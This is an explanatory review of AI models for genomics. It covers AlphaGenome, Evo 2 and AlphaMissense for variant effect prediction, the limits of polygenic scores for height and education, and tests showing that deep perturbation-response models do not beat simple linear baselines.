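Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome is a supervised model aimed mainly at variants outside protein-coding DNA, which make up more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in people. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues explain in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) that earlier models had to compromise between the length of DNA they took in and the detail of their predictions. SpliceAI, which predicts splicing, makes a prediction for every letter of DNA but takes in at most 10,000 letters at a time. Enformer and Borzoi take in roughly 200,000 to 500,000 letters but make one prediction per block of 128 or 32 letters, which blurs small features.

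AlphaGenome takes in about a million letters of DNA and can still make predictions for single letters. The long input is useful because an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts a gene's activity, can lie far from the gene. Of 471 pairs of enhancers and genes that experiments had confirmed, 465 fell within a million letters.

The first layers of the network detect short patterns all along the sequence and condense it into a coarser summary. Transformer layers, the kind that language models use, then relate distant parts of the summary to one another, and the last layers restore the fine detail. For human DNA, the network outputs 5,930 "tracks", each a set of predicted values for one kind of measurement in one type of cell or tissue. The 11 kinds of measurement include gene expression, splicing, how accessible the DNA is to proteins, and which distant stretches touch when the DNA folds.

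Avsec and colleagues first trained versions of AlphaGenome on three quarters of the reference genome and tested them on the rest. They then trained more versions on the whole genome. Finally, they taught a single student model to reproduce the output of these later versions on randomly mutated DNA. The student model scores a variant in under a second on one graphics chip. Language models can call AlphaGenome as a tool, as in *Paper2Agent* (2025).

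*Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* gives the recommended formula for scoring a variant's effect on a gene's expression:

score = log(A + 0.001) − log(R + 0.001)

R is the predicted RNA signal for the reference sequence, averaged over the parts of the gene that remain after splicing, and A is the same average for the altered sequence. The 0.001 prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. If a variant halves the predicted signal, its score is about −0.69. For DNA accessibility, the comparison covers a window of 501 letters centred on the variant, according to *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*.

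Avsec and colleagues ran 26 tests of variant effect prediction and compared AlphaGenome with the strongest outside model on each. AlphaGenome matched or beat that model on 25. The results below are given as AUROC or auPRC scores. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. AuPRC reflects how many of the variants a model flags are real positives, and guessing gives a score equal to the share of positives in the test set. A perfect model scores 1 on both.

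| Task | Measure | AlphaGenome | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a variant raise or lower a gene's expression? | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 (Borzoi) |
| By how much, and in which direction? | Rank correlation | 0.49 | 0.39 (Borzoi) |
| Which variants close to splice sites cause disease? | AuPRC | 0.57 | 0.55 (Pangolin) |
| Which missense variants cause disease by disrupting splicing? | AuPRC | 0.18 | 0.16 (DeltaSplice, Pangolin) |
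| Which rare variants disrupt splicing in a laboratory test? | AuPRC | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

AlphaGenome lost only the test in the last row. Several of its wins are narrow, which the count of 25 out of 26 doesn't show. The tests were also less strict than those in the CASP protein-folding contest, because AlphaGenome's developers chose them and the answers were not secret.

The improvement on gene expression matters more. Geneticists often know that a variant is associated with a disease without knowing whether it turns a nearby gene up or down, and a drug developer needs to know which. When Avsec and colleagues set a threshold at which the predicted direction was right 90% of the time, AlphaGenome predicted a direction for 41% of the known expression-altering variants in their test, compared with 19% for Borzoi. They also applied the model to 18,537 sets of candidate variants from genome-wide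 association studies. At a threshold calibrated to 80% accuracy, it predicted a direction for at least one variant in 49% of them, or for 11% of the sets under a more cautious rule.

Across 17,675 variants that alter gene expression, AlphaGenome could often predict whether expression would rise or fall, but it could barely tell a large effect from a small one. The rank correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.50, and it fell to 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues ignored direction and compared sizes alone.

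The paper's main example is a set of mutations found in patients with a form of leukaemia. They lie outside the gene TAL1 or in a part that the cell splices out, and they switch the gene on when it should be off. AlphaGenome predicted that one of them, a small insertion 7,500 letters from the gene, would raise TAL1's expression. Avsec and colleagues then altered the letters around the insertion one at a time to see which ones the prediction depended on, and found that the insertion had created a site where a protein called MYB can bind. Laboratory researchers had discovered the same mechanism in 2014. The analysis also pointed to a second site nearby whose role nobody knows yet.

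Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome still has trouble with differences between tissues and with control regions more than 100,000 letters from their gene, although it takes in a million letters at once. It covers only humans and mice. Because it predicts molecular effects, it has limited use for complex traits, which also depend on development and environment. Google DeepMind says in the documentation that it has not designed or validated AlphaGenome for predictions from a person's whole genome.

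The biochemist Larry Moran raises a different worry in Sandwalk's *Will AlphaGenome from Google DeepMind help us understand the human genome?* (2026). The training databases record biochemical activity wherever it occurs, and he believes that much of it does nothing for the organism. If he is right, a model could predict this activity perfectly and still mislead anyone who assumed that it mattered. Moran misdescribes the model as a kind of lookup against an annotated reference genome, but his main point doesn't depend on that. He would prefer to look for positions where half a million sequenced people show signs of natural selection against mutations.

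### Evo 2 and AlphaMissense

Evo 2, a DNA language model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learns from that kind of evidence too, but across species instead of people. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Like AlphaGenome, it can take in a million letters at once, but researchers often use much shorter sequences to score variants. *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families* describes a typical procedure. Researchers cut out 8,000 letters around the variant, compute the sequence's log-likelihood with and without it, repeat this for the opposite strand, and average the results from the two strands.

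Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that Evo 2 accurately predicts the effects of variants in BRCA1 without training on that task (zero-shot). BRCA1 encodes a protein that repairs DNA, and some of its variants raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. They also found representations inside the model that match known features of DNA, such as the boundaries of a gene's coding sections.

AlphaMissense, another Google DeepMind system, handles only missense variants. Its developers adapted it from AlphaFold and trained it to distinguish protein changes that are common in humans and other primates from changes that nobody has observed. Specializing seems to help. *Beyond the Black Box* compares several predictors on 39 variants of ACVRL1, a gene involved in an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. Of these, 28 were classed as harmful and 11 as harmless, which gives 308 pairs of one harmful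 and one harmless variant. AlphaMissense ranked about 288 pairs correctly (an AUROC of 0.935) and Evo 2 about 218 (0.708). The test covered only one gene and very few harmless variants, and it used a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 rather than the 40-billion-parameter one.

Evo 2's advantage is that it can score more kinds of mutations, including insertions and deletions, which AlphaMissense cannot score. According to *Computational Characterization of Pathogenic LMNA Missense Variants*, Evo 2 has outperformed established methods on insertions and deletions in coding DNA, but is only competitive with them on single-letter changes there.

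Some reported scores are much higher. The AI company Goodfire, which collaborated on Evo 2, trained a classifier on the model's internal representations. Goodfire's *evee explaining genetic variants* reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a public archive of variants that laboratories have judged harmful or harmless. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so this score is not comparable with Evo 2's zero-shot scores. Testing on ClinVar also makes predictors look better than they are, because clinical laboratories already use computer predictions as part of the evidence for their classifications.

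A model can also score well just by telling variant types apart, since some types are usually harmful and others usually aren't. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* describes a test by Jiang and colleagues on farm animal DNA. Evo 2's AUROC was 0.921 when the variants were of mixed types and 0.844 when harmful and harmless variants were matched by type. The lower score is still good, and it is more relevant to a doctor choosing between two similar variants.

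In September 2026, Google DeepMind combined its two approaches in *AlphaGenome Atlas*, which predicts the effects of all nine billion single-letter variants. It also gives each variant a single impact score based on AlphaGenome, AlphaMissense and how strongly evolution has conserved the position. Using conservation partly answers Moran's objection. The company says the score is the best available on many tests of disease-causing variants, but it has not validated AlphaGenome for clinical use.

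### Is pretraining on raw DNA worth it?

Evo 2 takes the approach that worked for text, training a very large model on all available data and then applying it to many tasks. The benefits of this approach are in doubt for gene regulation, where Tang and colleagues found that pretrained DNA language models offered no substantial advantage over older supervised methods.

In *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, Li, Luo and Huang (2026) took the internal representations of three DNA language models, including Evo 2, and of supervised models such as Enformer and Borzoi, and trained the same small network on top of each to predict gene expression. The supervised models' representations were clearly better for predicting which genes are more active than others, which isn't surprising because those models had already trained on expression data from similar cells. But when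 the small network received raw DNA letters instead of a pretrained model's representations, the correlation between its predictions and the real values was close to zero. Pretraining on DNA alone had therefore taught the language models something about gene expression, though less than the supervised models had learned from laboratory measurements.

### Differences between people

A model can be good at predicting which of two genes is more active and still be useless for predicting in which of two people a given gene is more active. The second problem is much harder because the DNA around one gene differs between people at only about 0.01% of positions, while two different genes have thoroughly different sequences. Models such as Enformer and AlphaGenome also train on a reference genome, which contains one version of each gene, so their training data doesn't include comparisons between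 two versions of the same human gene.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues and Sasse and colleagues independently tested how well Enformer predicts differences in gene expression between people from their DNA. For many genes, the people it predicted to have higher expression tended to have lower expression.

AlphaGenome predicts differences in gene expression between people better than Enformer does, but its predictions still correlate negatively with measured expression in more than a quarter of cases. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested it on 300 genes in up to 50 tissues, using genomes and RNA measurements from 953 people. Across 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, 72% of AlphaGenome's correlations were positive, compared with 45% of Enformer's, which is slightly worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. For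 the gene CUTALP in lung tissue, the correlation rose from −0.81 with Enformer to +0.82 with AlphaGenome.

Shen's study is a single-author preprint, but it includes the right baseline. He also trained two much older methods on the same people, one gene at a time: Elastic Net, a form of linear regression, and Random Forest, which combines many decision trees. Both did better than AlphaGenome overall. AlphaGenome significantly outperformed Elastic Net in only 218 of the combinations and Random Forest in 63. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGenome, which had no training on individuals, but that doesn't matter to a researcher who wants the best prediction.

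A neural network should have an advantage where effects don't simply add up, and Shen's data give a rough idea of how common such effects are. Random Forest, which can represent them, significantly beat linear regression in about 1.7% of 377,857 combinations of gene and tissue. The true share may be higher, because a study of 953 people would miss subtle interactions. But for most genes, a sum of small effects seems to describe how people differ fairly well, leaving little for a more sophisticated model to improve.

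Training the new models on individuals too might solve this problem. Li and colleagues trained models on 50 people and tested them on others. This worked reasonably well for genes included in the training. Without such training, AlphaGenome was the best of the models, but its correlations were modest, and for the immune gene HLA-DQA1 its correlation was −0.15. The best retrained model reached 0.74 on that gene. On average, however, that model did only about as well as a linear model fitted to each gene separately, and the benefit of retraining shrank when Li and colleagues trained on Europeans and tested on Yoruba people from Nigeria.

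None of the models was reliable for genes left out of training. Li and colleagues increased the number of people from 50 to 250, but the correlation of the model they tested stayed close to zero. *BEND 2.0* (2026) reports the same pattern with a simpler method and more people. It fitted linear models to the DNA of 729 people around 557 genes, then measured how much accuracy fell when genomes were shuffled among people from the same population. Using the correct genome improved the correlation by up to 0.062 at genes used in training, but by practically nothing at new gene regions.

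This failure matters because the point of a sequence model is to learn general rules. A model that had learned how DNA controls genes should be able to apply that knowledge to a gene whose variation was not in its training data. The retrained models instead seem to have learned a separate set of associations for each gene, which linear regression can do with far less computing.

More data may still help. The review *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* lists the main datasets that pair whole genomes with gene expression, and the largest has only 1,894 donors. Li and colleagues also found that adding a measurement of how accessible each person's DNA was moderately improved predictions for new genes. This suggests part of the missing information isn't in the nearby DNA sequence, in which case sequencing more people would not supply it.

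### Have these models found anything new?

Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks DNA models are oversold. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, he argues that models cannot predict how genes behave from DNA alone, because different types of cell share the same DNA. He adds that claims about billions of mutations are close to unfalsifiable, since nobody will pay to test more than a few of them. He also complains that outside groups have not verified the predictions, and says he has yet to see a DNA model produce anything that wasn't already known.

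Salzberg's argument about cell types is weaker than it sounds, because AlphaGenome makes separate predictions for each of the many cell types in its training data. The same DNA can therefore yield different predictions for liver and blood. The argument does hold for cell types and conditions that nobody has measured, and the model's developers acknowledge that AlphaGenome has difficulty with tissue differences even where measurements exist.

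Researchers don't need to test all nine billion predictions to find out how accurate they are. They could draw a few thousand variants at random, measure their effects and publish the error rate. Some of the tests that Avsec and colleagues used, including the one AlphaGenome lost, come from experiments that measured many variants at once.

Some independent laboratory work has now tested such predictions, though not much. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, used AlphaGenome to look for variants that reduce the activity of RHD, the gene that makes a person's blood group Rh-positive. They edited two sites only 12 DNA letters apart in a line of human leukaemia cells. The edit that AlphaGenome scored highly reduced the gene's expression, and the low-scoring edit had a much smaller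 effect. Measurements of RNA and of protein on the cells' surface both showed this. However, the editing tool also changed some neighbouring letters, and results from two sites in one cell line can't establish an error rate.

The Arc Institute reports experiments on DNA that Evo 2 helped to design. Its researchers further trained the model on thousands of genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, had it write new ones, and tested 285 designs. Sixteen of them multiplied and inhibited the growth of the target bacteria. In another project, researchers used Evo 2 with Enformer and Borzoi to design DNA whose accessible and inaccessible stretches would spell words in Morse code. When collaborators inserted this DNA into mouse stem cells, the measured pattern closely matched the predicted one, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95. A harder task, designing DNA that would be at least twice as accessible in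 one human cell type as in another, succeeded in 4 of 24 attempts. Because these sequences were new, the models can't have succeeded by recalling measurements of them. However, designing working sequences is engineering rather than the kind of discovery Salzberg asked for.

The best answer to Salzberg so far comes from the work around AlphaGenome Atlas. Researchers at the Broad Institute used its impact score to re-examine rare-disease cases that earlier analysis had failed to solve, and found an overlooked variant in DNM1, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant created a false splice site and lengthened the protein. Experiments confirmed this and found nearby variants with similar effects. In a second project, Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the predictions to group rare non-coding variants in 54,000 UK Biobank participants,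 and found 22% more associations with blood protein levels. Both accounts come from Google DeepMind and describe work by its own collaborators, so they don't meet Salzberg's demand for independent verification. The DNM1 finding matters a great deal to the family concerned, but it is a modest one for biology, because the gene's role in epilepsy and the way a false splice site does damage were already known.

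The evidence here supports only one of the three meanings of "dominate", predictive dominance, and only for part of the field. AlphaGenome is usually the best general tool available for predicting the molecular effects of single variants, though often by a small margin. A linear regression that can run on a laptop still does better on average at predicting differences between people. In the DNM1 case, people chose the unsolved cases, used the model to narrow the search, and did the experiments that confirmed its prediction.

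## How much can be predicted about a person from the genome?

Models such as AlphaGenome predict what a variant does inside a cell. A polygenic score instead predicts a trait directly, such as a person's height or risk of diabetes, by adding up the effects of many variants. Geneticists have enough data on height to bring this method close to its limit, so the results for height give a good idea of how much a better algorithm could improve predictions.

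### Building a score

With effects taken from a genome-wide association study, a person's score is

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

where each x is the number of copies the person has (0, 1 or 2) and each β is the estimated effect of one copy. Suppose three variants change height by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 cm per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of +0.4 cm. Real scores use thousands of variants, and some use more than a million. Because neighbouring variants are often inherited together, plain addition would count one signal several times, so the software estimates their effects jointly. Researchers then test the score on held-out people.

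Researchers usually report the accuracy of a genetic score as the variance explained, or R², which is the square of the correlation between the score and the trait. Among adults of one sex, the standard deviation of height is about 7 cm, which gives a variance of 49. A score with an R² of 0.45 accounts for 45% of that variance and leaves about 27, so its typical error is the square root of 27, or 5.2 cm. Guessing the average height for everyone gives a typical error of 7 cm, so the score reduces the error by only about a quarter.

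### Heritability as a ceiling

The heritability captured by a set of variants, written h², is the share of a trait's variation that the best possible weighted sum of those variants would explain. A real score uses estimated weights, so it explains less than h². The size of the gap depends mainly on the size of the study.

Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, worked out how accurate such estimates should be. In terms of variance explained, their result is

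R² = h² × N h² / (N h² + M)

N is the number of people in the study, and M is the effective number of independent segments in the genome, allowing for neighbouring variants that are inherited together. Each segment's estimated effect contains random error, which shrinks as N grows. The score adds up M of these errors, so it contains noise of about M/N alongside a true genetic signal of h². The fraction in the formula is the signal divided by the signal plus the noise.

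If h² = 0.5 and, for illustration, M = 60,000, R² is about 0.23 with 100,000 people, 0.45 with one million and 0.49 with five million. The first 100,000 people bring R² almost halfway to its ceiling of 0.5, while going from one million to five million adds only 0.04.

In simulations of continuous traits such as height, Daetwyler and colleagues found that the formula predicted accuracy to within about 4%. The simulated variants were independent and their effects added up, as the formula assumes. Applying the formula to real genomes is harder because M is uncertain. *Predictive performance of genomic selection methods for carcass traits*, a study of beef cattle, found that the formula overestimated accuracy with one common way of calculating M and underestimated it with another. The formula is therefore more reliable for showing how returns diminish than for giving an exact R².

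The fraction never exceeds 1, however large N becomes, so R² cannot pass 0.5 in this example. The same limit applies to every additive analysis of the same variants, whatever software performs it, because h² is the R² of the best possible sum. To get past it, researchers must measure more variants or find effects that aren't additive.

A further limit is that identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, so any algorithm that reads only DNA has to make the same prediction for both. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) includes a table of twin and adoption studies that gives a correlation of 0.77 between the IQs of identical twins raised apart, though from only 87 pairs. If that figure is right and the twins' environments were unrelated, even a perfect reading of the genome could explain at most 77% of the variation in IQ.

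These ceilings can vary, because heritability describes one population in one range of environments. It can be much lower where many children are poor or malnourished. Even a highly heritable trait such as height can change across a whole population. Hsu notes that average height in European countries rose by almost two standard deviations as nutrition and hygiene improved.

### The record for height

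The first three genome-wide studies of height included more than 50,000 people in total and found 54 associated regions. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, these regions explained only about 5% of the variation. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that a later study of 180,000 people found 180 variants, which explained about 10%. The formula would predict much more from samples this large, but it applies to scores that use every segment, and these early scores left out any that didn't reach statistical significance.

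Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, built a score from the 12,111 variants they had found in a study of 5.4 million people. It explained 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry who had not taken part in the study. A score using about 1.1 million variants, most of them not individually significant, explained 45%. Common variants are thought to account for 40–50% of the variation, so this score explains roughly as much as they allow.

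Larger samples brought diminishing returns, much as the formula suggests. When Yengo and colleagues increased the number of Europeans in their sample from 2.5 million to 4 million, they found 40% more variants, but the variance explained rose by less than 2.7 percentage points.

The average of two parents' heights explained 43.8% of the variation in their children's height, about the same as the best genetic score. Combining the parental average with the genetic score raised this to 55.2%. The score adds information because siblings inherit different variants but have the same parental average.

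Twin studies put the heritability of height at around 80%, so common variants leave much of it unexplained. Rare variants probably account for part of the rest. Whole-genome sequencing can detect them, but measuring their effects still takes a lot of people. A variant that one person in 5,000 carries and that changes height by 3.5 cm, half a standard deviation, explains about 0.005% of the variation in the population. By the rule for genome-wide studies (40 divided by the share explained), detecting its effect reliably would take about 800,000 people.

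For many other traits, studies are far from finding even all the common variants involved. Yengo and colleagues estimate that a map as complete as the one for height would need 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index, if earlier projections were too low by the same proportion as they were for height. A disease record also contains less information than a height measurement, because it shows only whether someone is affected. For a study with one person per segment and a heritability of 0.5, Daetwyler and colleagues found that the expected correlation between predicted and true genetic values was 0.58 for a continuous trait, but only 0.38 for a disease that affects 10% of a random sample. Recruiting equal numbers of patients and healthy people raised the correlation for the disease to 0.53.

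### Hsu's forecast

In 2014, genetic data could predict only 1–2% of the variation in education and IQ, according to *SRG 4*, the notes for an online reading group on machine superintelligence. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, forecast that data from about a million people would be enough to predict cognitive ability well. He hoped to explain 60–70% of the variation, which would give a typical error of about 8 IQ points. He expected studies of height to reach the necessary size within five years, and studies of cognitive ability perhaps within ten.

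Hsu estimated that roughly 10,000 variants influence each trait. He used the mathematics of compressed sensing, which recovers a few important quantities from a much larger set of candidates, to calculate that a study needs around 100 people for each such variant. The estimate of 10,000 was uncertain because the noise in his data was larger than the signal, but it is close to the 12,111 associations later found for height.

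The forecast of predictive power has been less accurate. Even with data from 5.4 million people, genetic scores explain only 45% of the variation in height. For education, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied 1.1 million people, and their scores explained 11–13% of the variation in years of schooling and 7–10% in cognitive test performance. Okbay and colleagues (2022) increased the sample to about three million, but their scores still explained only 12–16% of the variation in schooling.

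Hsu apparently overestimated how much of the variation common variants capture. Under the formula, with h² = 0.65 and M = 60,000, a million people should give an R² of about 0.6, so his sample size was reasonable if the variants captured as much as he hoped. But an R² of 0.14 from three million people implies a ceiling of only about 0.16 for years of schooling. Part of the shortfall may come from pooling countries and generations with very different school systems, which blurs the effects. In any case, a better algorithm for the same data would not have made his forecast accurate.

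### Neural networks against simple sums

Unlike a sum, a neural network can represent interactions between variants, but Hsu explains why this advantage could be small. If one person in 50 carries a certain variant and one in 50 carries another, only about one in 2,500 carries both. An interaction that requires both will therefore affect few people, and a sum can account for most of the differences among the rest. Hsu describes biology as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets". Relatives also resemble one another roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, as expected if effects mostly add up.

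Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested neural networks on up to 28 traits using data from 125,000 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. They trained each network twice, once normally and once with its nonlinear parts switched off, so that it could only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. They compared both versions with a published linear score for the same trait.

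The networks that could represent interactions did better than those that could not, with a median improvement in R² of 6.9%. But their R² was typically 93% of what the published linear score achieved. When environmental information such as lifestyle was added, these networks still did worse than a linear model with the same information, reaching 95% of its R².

Kelemen and colleagues also found that a network can easily appear to detect interactions where there are none. Two measured variants may together predict whether a person carries a third, unmeasured one. The third variant's effect can then look like an interaction between the first two, even if it acts alone. In simulated traits with no interactions, the full networks beat the additive ones by 3.7%. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each variant by its weight in the published linear score before giving it to the network.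 Even with these weights, the networks did worse than the linear score. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the networks if the published scores drew on more people than the 75,000 used for training.

Neural networks have predicted better than linear models in some comparisons. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* (2023) tested eight traits in 413,736 UK Biobank participants, and its network outperformed a linear model for type 1 diabetes by 0.04 in AUROC. *Deep learning-based polygenic risk analysis for Alzheimer's disease prediction* (2023) reports that a network outperformed two kinds of linear score. Its main comparison, 0.84 against 0.74, is weaker evidence because the lower figure comes from other research. In both diseases, a few variants have unusually large effects, which may make interactions easier to detect. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked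 neural network for predicting polygenic risk score*, claim success across a broader range of traits, including height and body mass index, but they all work for a genetic testing company, and the result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it.

Larger samples could reveal more interactions, but the 12,111 variants associated with height form about 73 million pairs to search, and far more groups of three. Kelemen and colleagues also simulated an extreme trait that depended entirely on four-way interactions. The full networks performed only about 10% better than the additive ones, because a sum can approximate even such a trait quite well.

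### What a better algorithm can repair

A better algorithm helps most when data are scarce, because it can exclude variants that have no effect. Daetwyler and colleagues give an example with 10,000 people and 1,000 variants that affect a trait. If researchers know which variants matter, they can expect to explain half of the genetic variation. If they don't know which 1,000 of 100,000 candidates matter and estimate each effect separately, they can expect to explain about 1%.

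Biological knowledge can supply some of the missing information. *Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations* (2025) describes a model that estimates the size of a variant's effect from facts about its surroundings, such as whether evolution has conserved them. Including this information improved predictions of height, body mass index and asthma on chromosomes left out of training. A large transformer did substantially better than simpler models, provided that the training method accounted for correlations between neighbouring variants. AI trained on DNA could be valuable even if the final score remains a weighted sum, because it could help choose the weights.

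A better algorithm helps less as the sample grows. Suppose biological knowledge reduced the effective number of segments from 60,000 to 10,000, with h² still at 0.5. By the formula, R² would rise from 0.23 to 0.42 in a study of 100,000 people, but only from 0.49 to 0.50 in a study of five million. The algorithm could therefore improve prediction a lot for schizophrenia, where samples are far too small. For height in Europeans, it could add very little unless it had new variants or real interactions to work with.

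### Other ancestries and other families

The best height score explains 45% of the variation in people of European ancestry, but only 14–24% in people of other ancestries. A score often relies on a variant that has no effect on height but usually accompanies one that does. In another population, the two may occur together less often, or the variant with the effect may be more or less common. These differences explain up to about 84% of the loss of accuracy between European and African ancestries. Yengo and colleagues found that variants had similar effects on height across groups, so different effects are not the main reason for the loss.

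An algorithm that identified the right variant in each region could therefore recover much of the loss, but more varied data would help too. About 76% of the participants (4.1 million) had mainly European ancestry, and 5.5% (294,000) had mainly African ancestry. Yengo and colleagues built a separate score from each group. Among people of African ancestry, the score from the African-ancestry group explained 8.5% of the variation, while the score from the European group explained only 6–7%, although the European sample was fourteen times larger.

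Scores are also less accurate within families. The score built from 12,111 variants explains 40% of the variation in height among Europeans, but about 33% of the variation between siblings. In the general population, differences between families can make a score more accurate, for instance because tall people tend to have children with other tall people. Comparing siblings removes those differences and isolates the effects of the variants each sibling inherited.

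The loss is more serious for education, because parents provide both a child's genes and the home the child grows up in. Okbay and colleagues found that a score's association with schooling fell by roughly half once they accounted for the parents' scores. A more powerful model trained on millions of unrelated people would not separate the two influences, and might just use both to predict better. To tell them apart, researchers need DNA from parents or siblings, which most large collections have for only a small minority of participants.

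## Can models predict how a cell responds to a genetic change?

A polygenic score for a disease does not show what would happen if a drug switched off one of the genes involved. Researchers can find out for a given type of cell by switching the gene off and measuring how thousands of other genes respond. No laboratory could do this for every pair of genes in every type of cell, and some cells barely survive outside the body. Biologists therefore want a model that takes gene expression in untreated cells and the names of one or more genes to turn up or down, and predicts the resulting gene expression. They often call such a model a virtual cell, although it predicts only one part of what a cell does.

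### How researchers produce the data

The data come from perturbation experiments, which change something and measure what follows. CRISPR, a technique for targeting chosen stretches of DNA, lets researchers run thousands of these experiments in one dish. A short piece of RNA, called a guide, leads a protein to a particular gene. One version of the protein blocks the gene and reduces its expression (a knockdown), and another increases its expression. In a method called Perturb-seq, researchers give a large population of cells a mixture of guides, in amounts small enough that most cells take up only one. They then isolate the cells, attach a different molecular barcode to each cell's RNA and sequence all the RNA together. The barcode shows which cell an RNA copy came from, and the guide shows which gene was targeted in that cell.

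*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes two such experiments, one covering 1,543 perturbations and the other 1,092. Each measured over 170,000 cells, or little more than 100 per perturbation. The RNA counts are also incomplete, since many current methods capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, according to the drug company Cellular Intelligence. Measuring a cell destroys it, so researchers can't observe the same cell before and after the perturbation. Instead, they compare the average of the treated cells with the average of untreated control cells.

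Single-cell atlases are much larger, but most of their cells come from tissue that nobody has altered. Foundation models such as Geneformer and scGPT learn from tens of millions of these cells. Like a DNA language model, Geneformer is trained to fill in hidden parts of its input, which is a list of a cell's genes ranked by expression. scGPT does something similar with expression levels. To simulate switching off a gene, a researcher can set its expression to zero and see what the model predicts for the others. Researchers hope that a model that has learned which genes usually rise and fall together can also predict what happens when one of them changes.

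### The test against simple baselines

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. Five were foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE), and the other two were GEARS and CPA.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues first used data from an earlier experiment that had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. They trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

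One baseline predicted no change from the control cells. The other, the additive baseline, assumed that the effects of two genes simply add up:

prediction = (expression after A) + (expression after B) − (expression in control cells)

Expression is on a logarithmic scale here, so adding two effects means multiplying the fold changes. In an invented example using base-2 logarithms, gene X has an expression of 5.0 in control cells, 6.0 after boosting A and 5.5 after boosting B. The additive prediction for boosting both is 6.0 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.5. Gene Y goes from 3.0 to 2.0 after boosting A and stays at 3.0 after boosting B, so the prediction for boosting both is 2.0.

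If the experiment gives 6.2 for X and 2.4 for Y, the additive baseline is off by 0.3 and 0.4. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues combined these errors by squaring them, summing them and taking the square root, which gives 0.5 in this example. The no-change baseline predicts 5.0 and 3.0, for a combined error of about 1.34. The real test used the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which used no data on pairs. The result was the same when the researchers used other measures of accuracy or looked only at the genes that changed most.

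The additive baseline can't predict interactions between genes, so a deep model should have an advantage there. In the full dataset, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene, or about 4%. None of the models was better at finding them than the no-change baseline, which assumes that boosting two genes together has no effect, and so counts as predicting an interaction wherever their separate effects are large. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and it was even rarer for such a prediction to be correct. For most measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had boosted.

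A harder task is to predict the effect of knocking down a gene that the model has never seen anyone alter. For this, the researchers used two datasets from K562 and one from RPE1, a line of cells from the retina. They left out scFoundation, whose required genes were mostly missing from the data, and CPA, which wasn't designed for this task. One baseline predicted the average response to all the knockdowns in the training data, whatever the gene. Another was a linear model:

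predicted expression = **G W P**ᵀ + **b**

Here **b** is each gene's average expression across the training knockdowns, **G** contains ten numbers describing each measured gene, **P** contains ten numbers describing each knocked-down gene, and **W** contains the weights fitted to the data. In the basic version, **G** and **P** both come from how genes responded in the training experiments, so the model assumes that genes that respond alike also have similar effects on other genes.

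No deep model consistently beat the linear model or even the average. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then gave the linear model the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from their atlases. This helped only slightly more than random numbers would have. The version that consistently performed best used descriptions learned from knockdowns in the other cell line.

The study seems fair to the models. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, and even gave UCE and scBERT some of the true test values. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, mostly from cancer cells, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately excluded from its training. But other groups have found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*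 that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found in *Systema* that averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

### Were the measures at fault?

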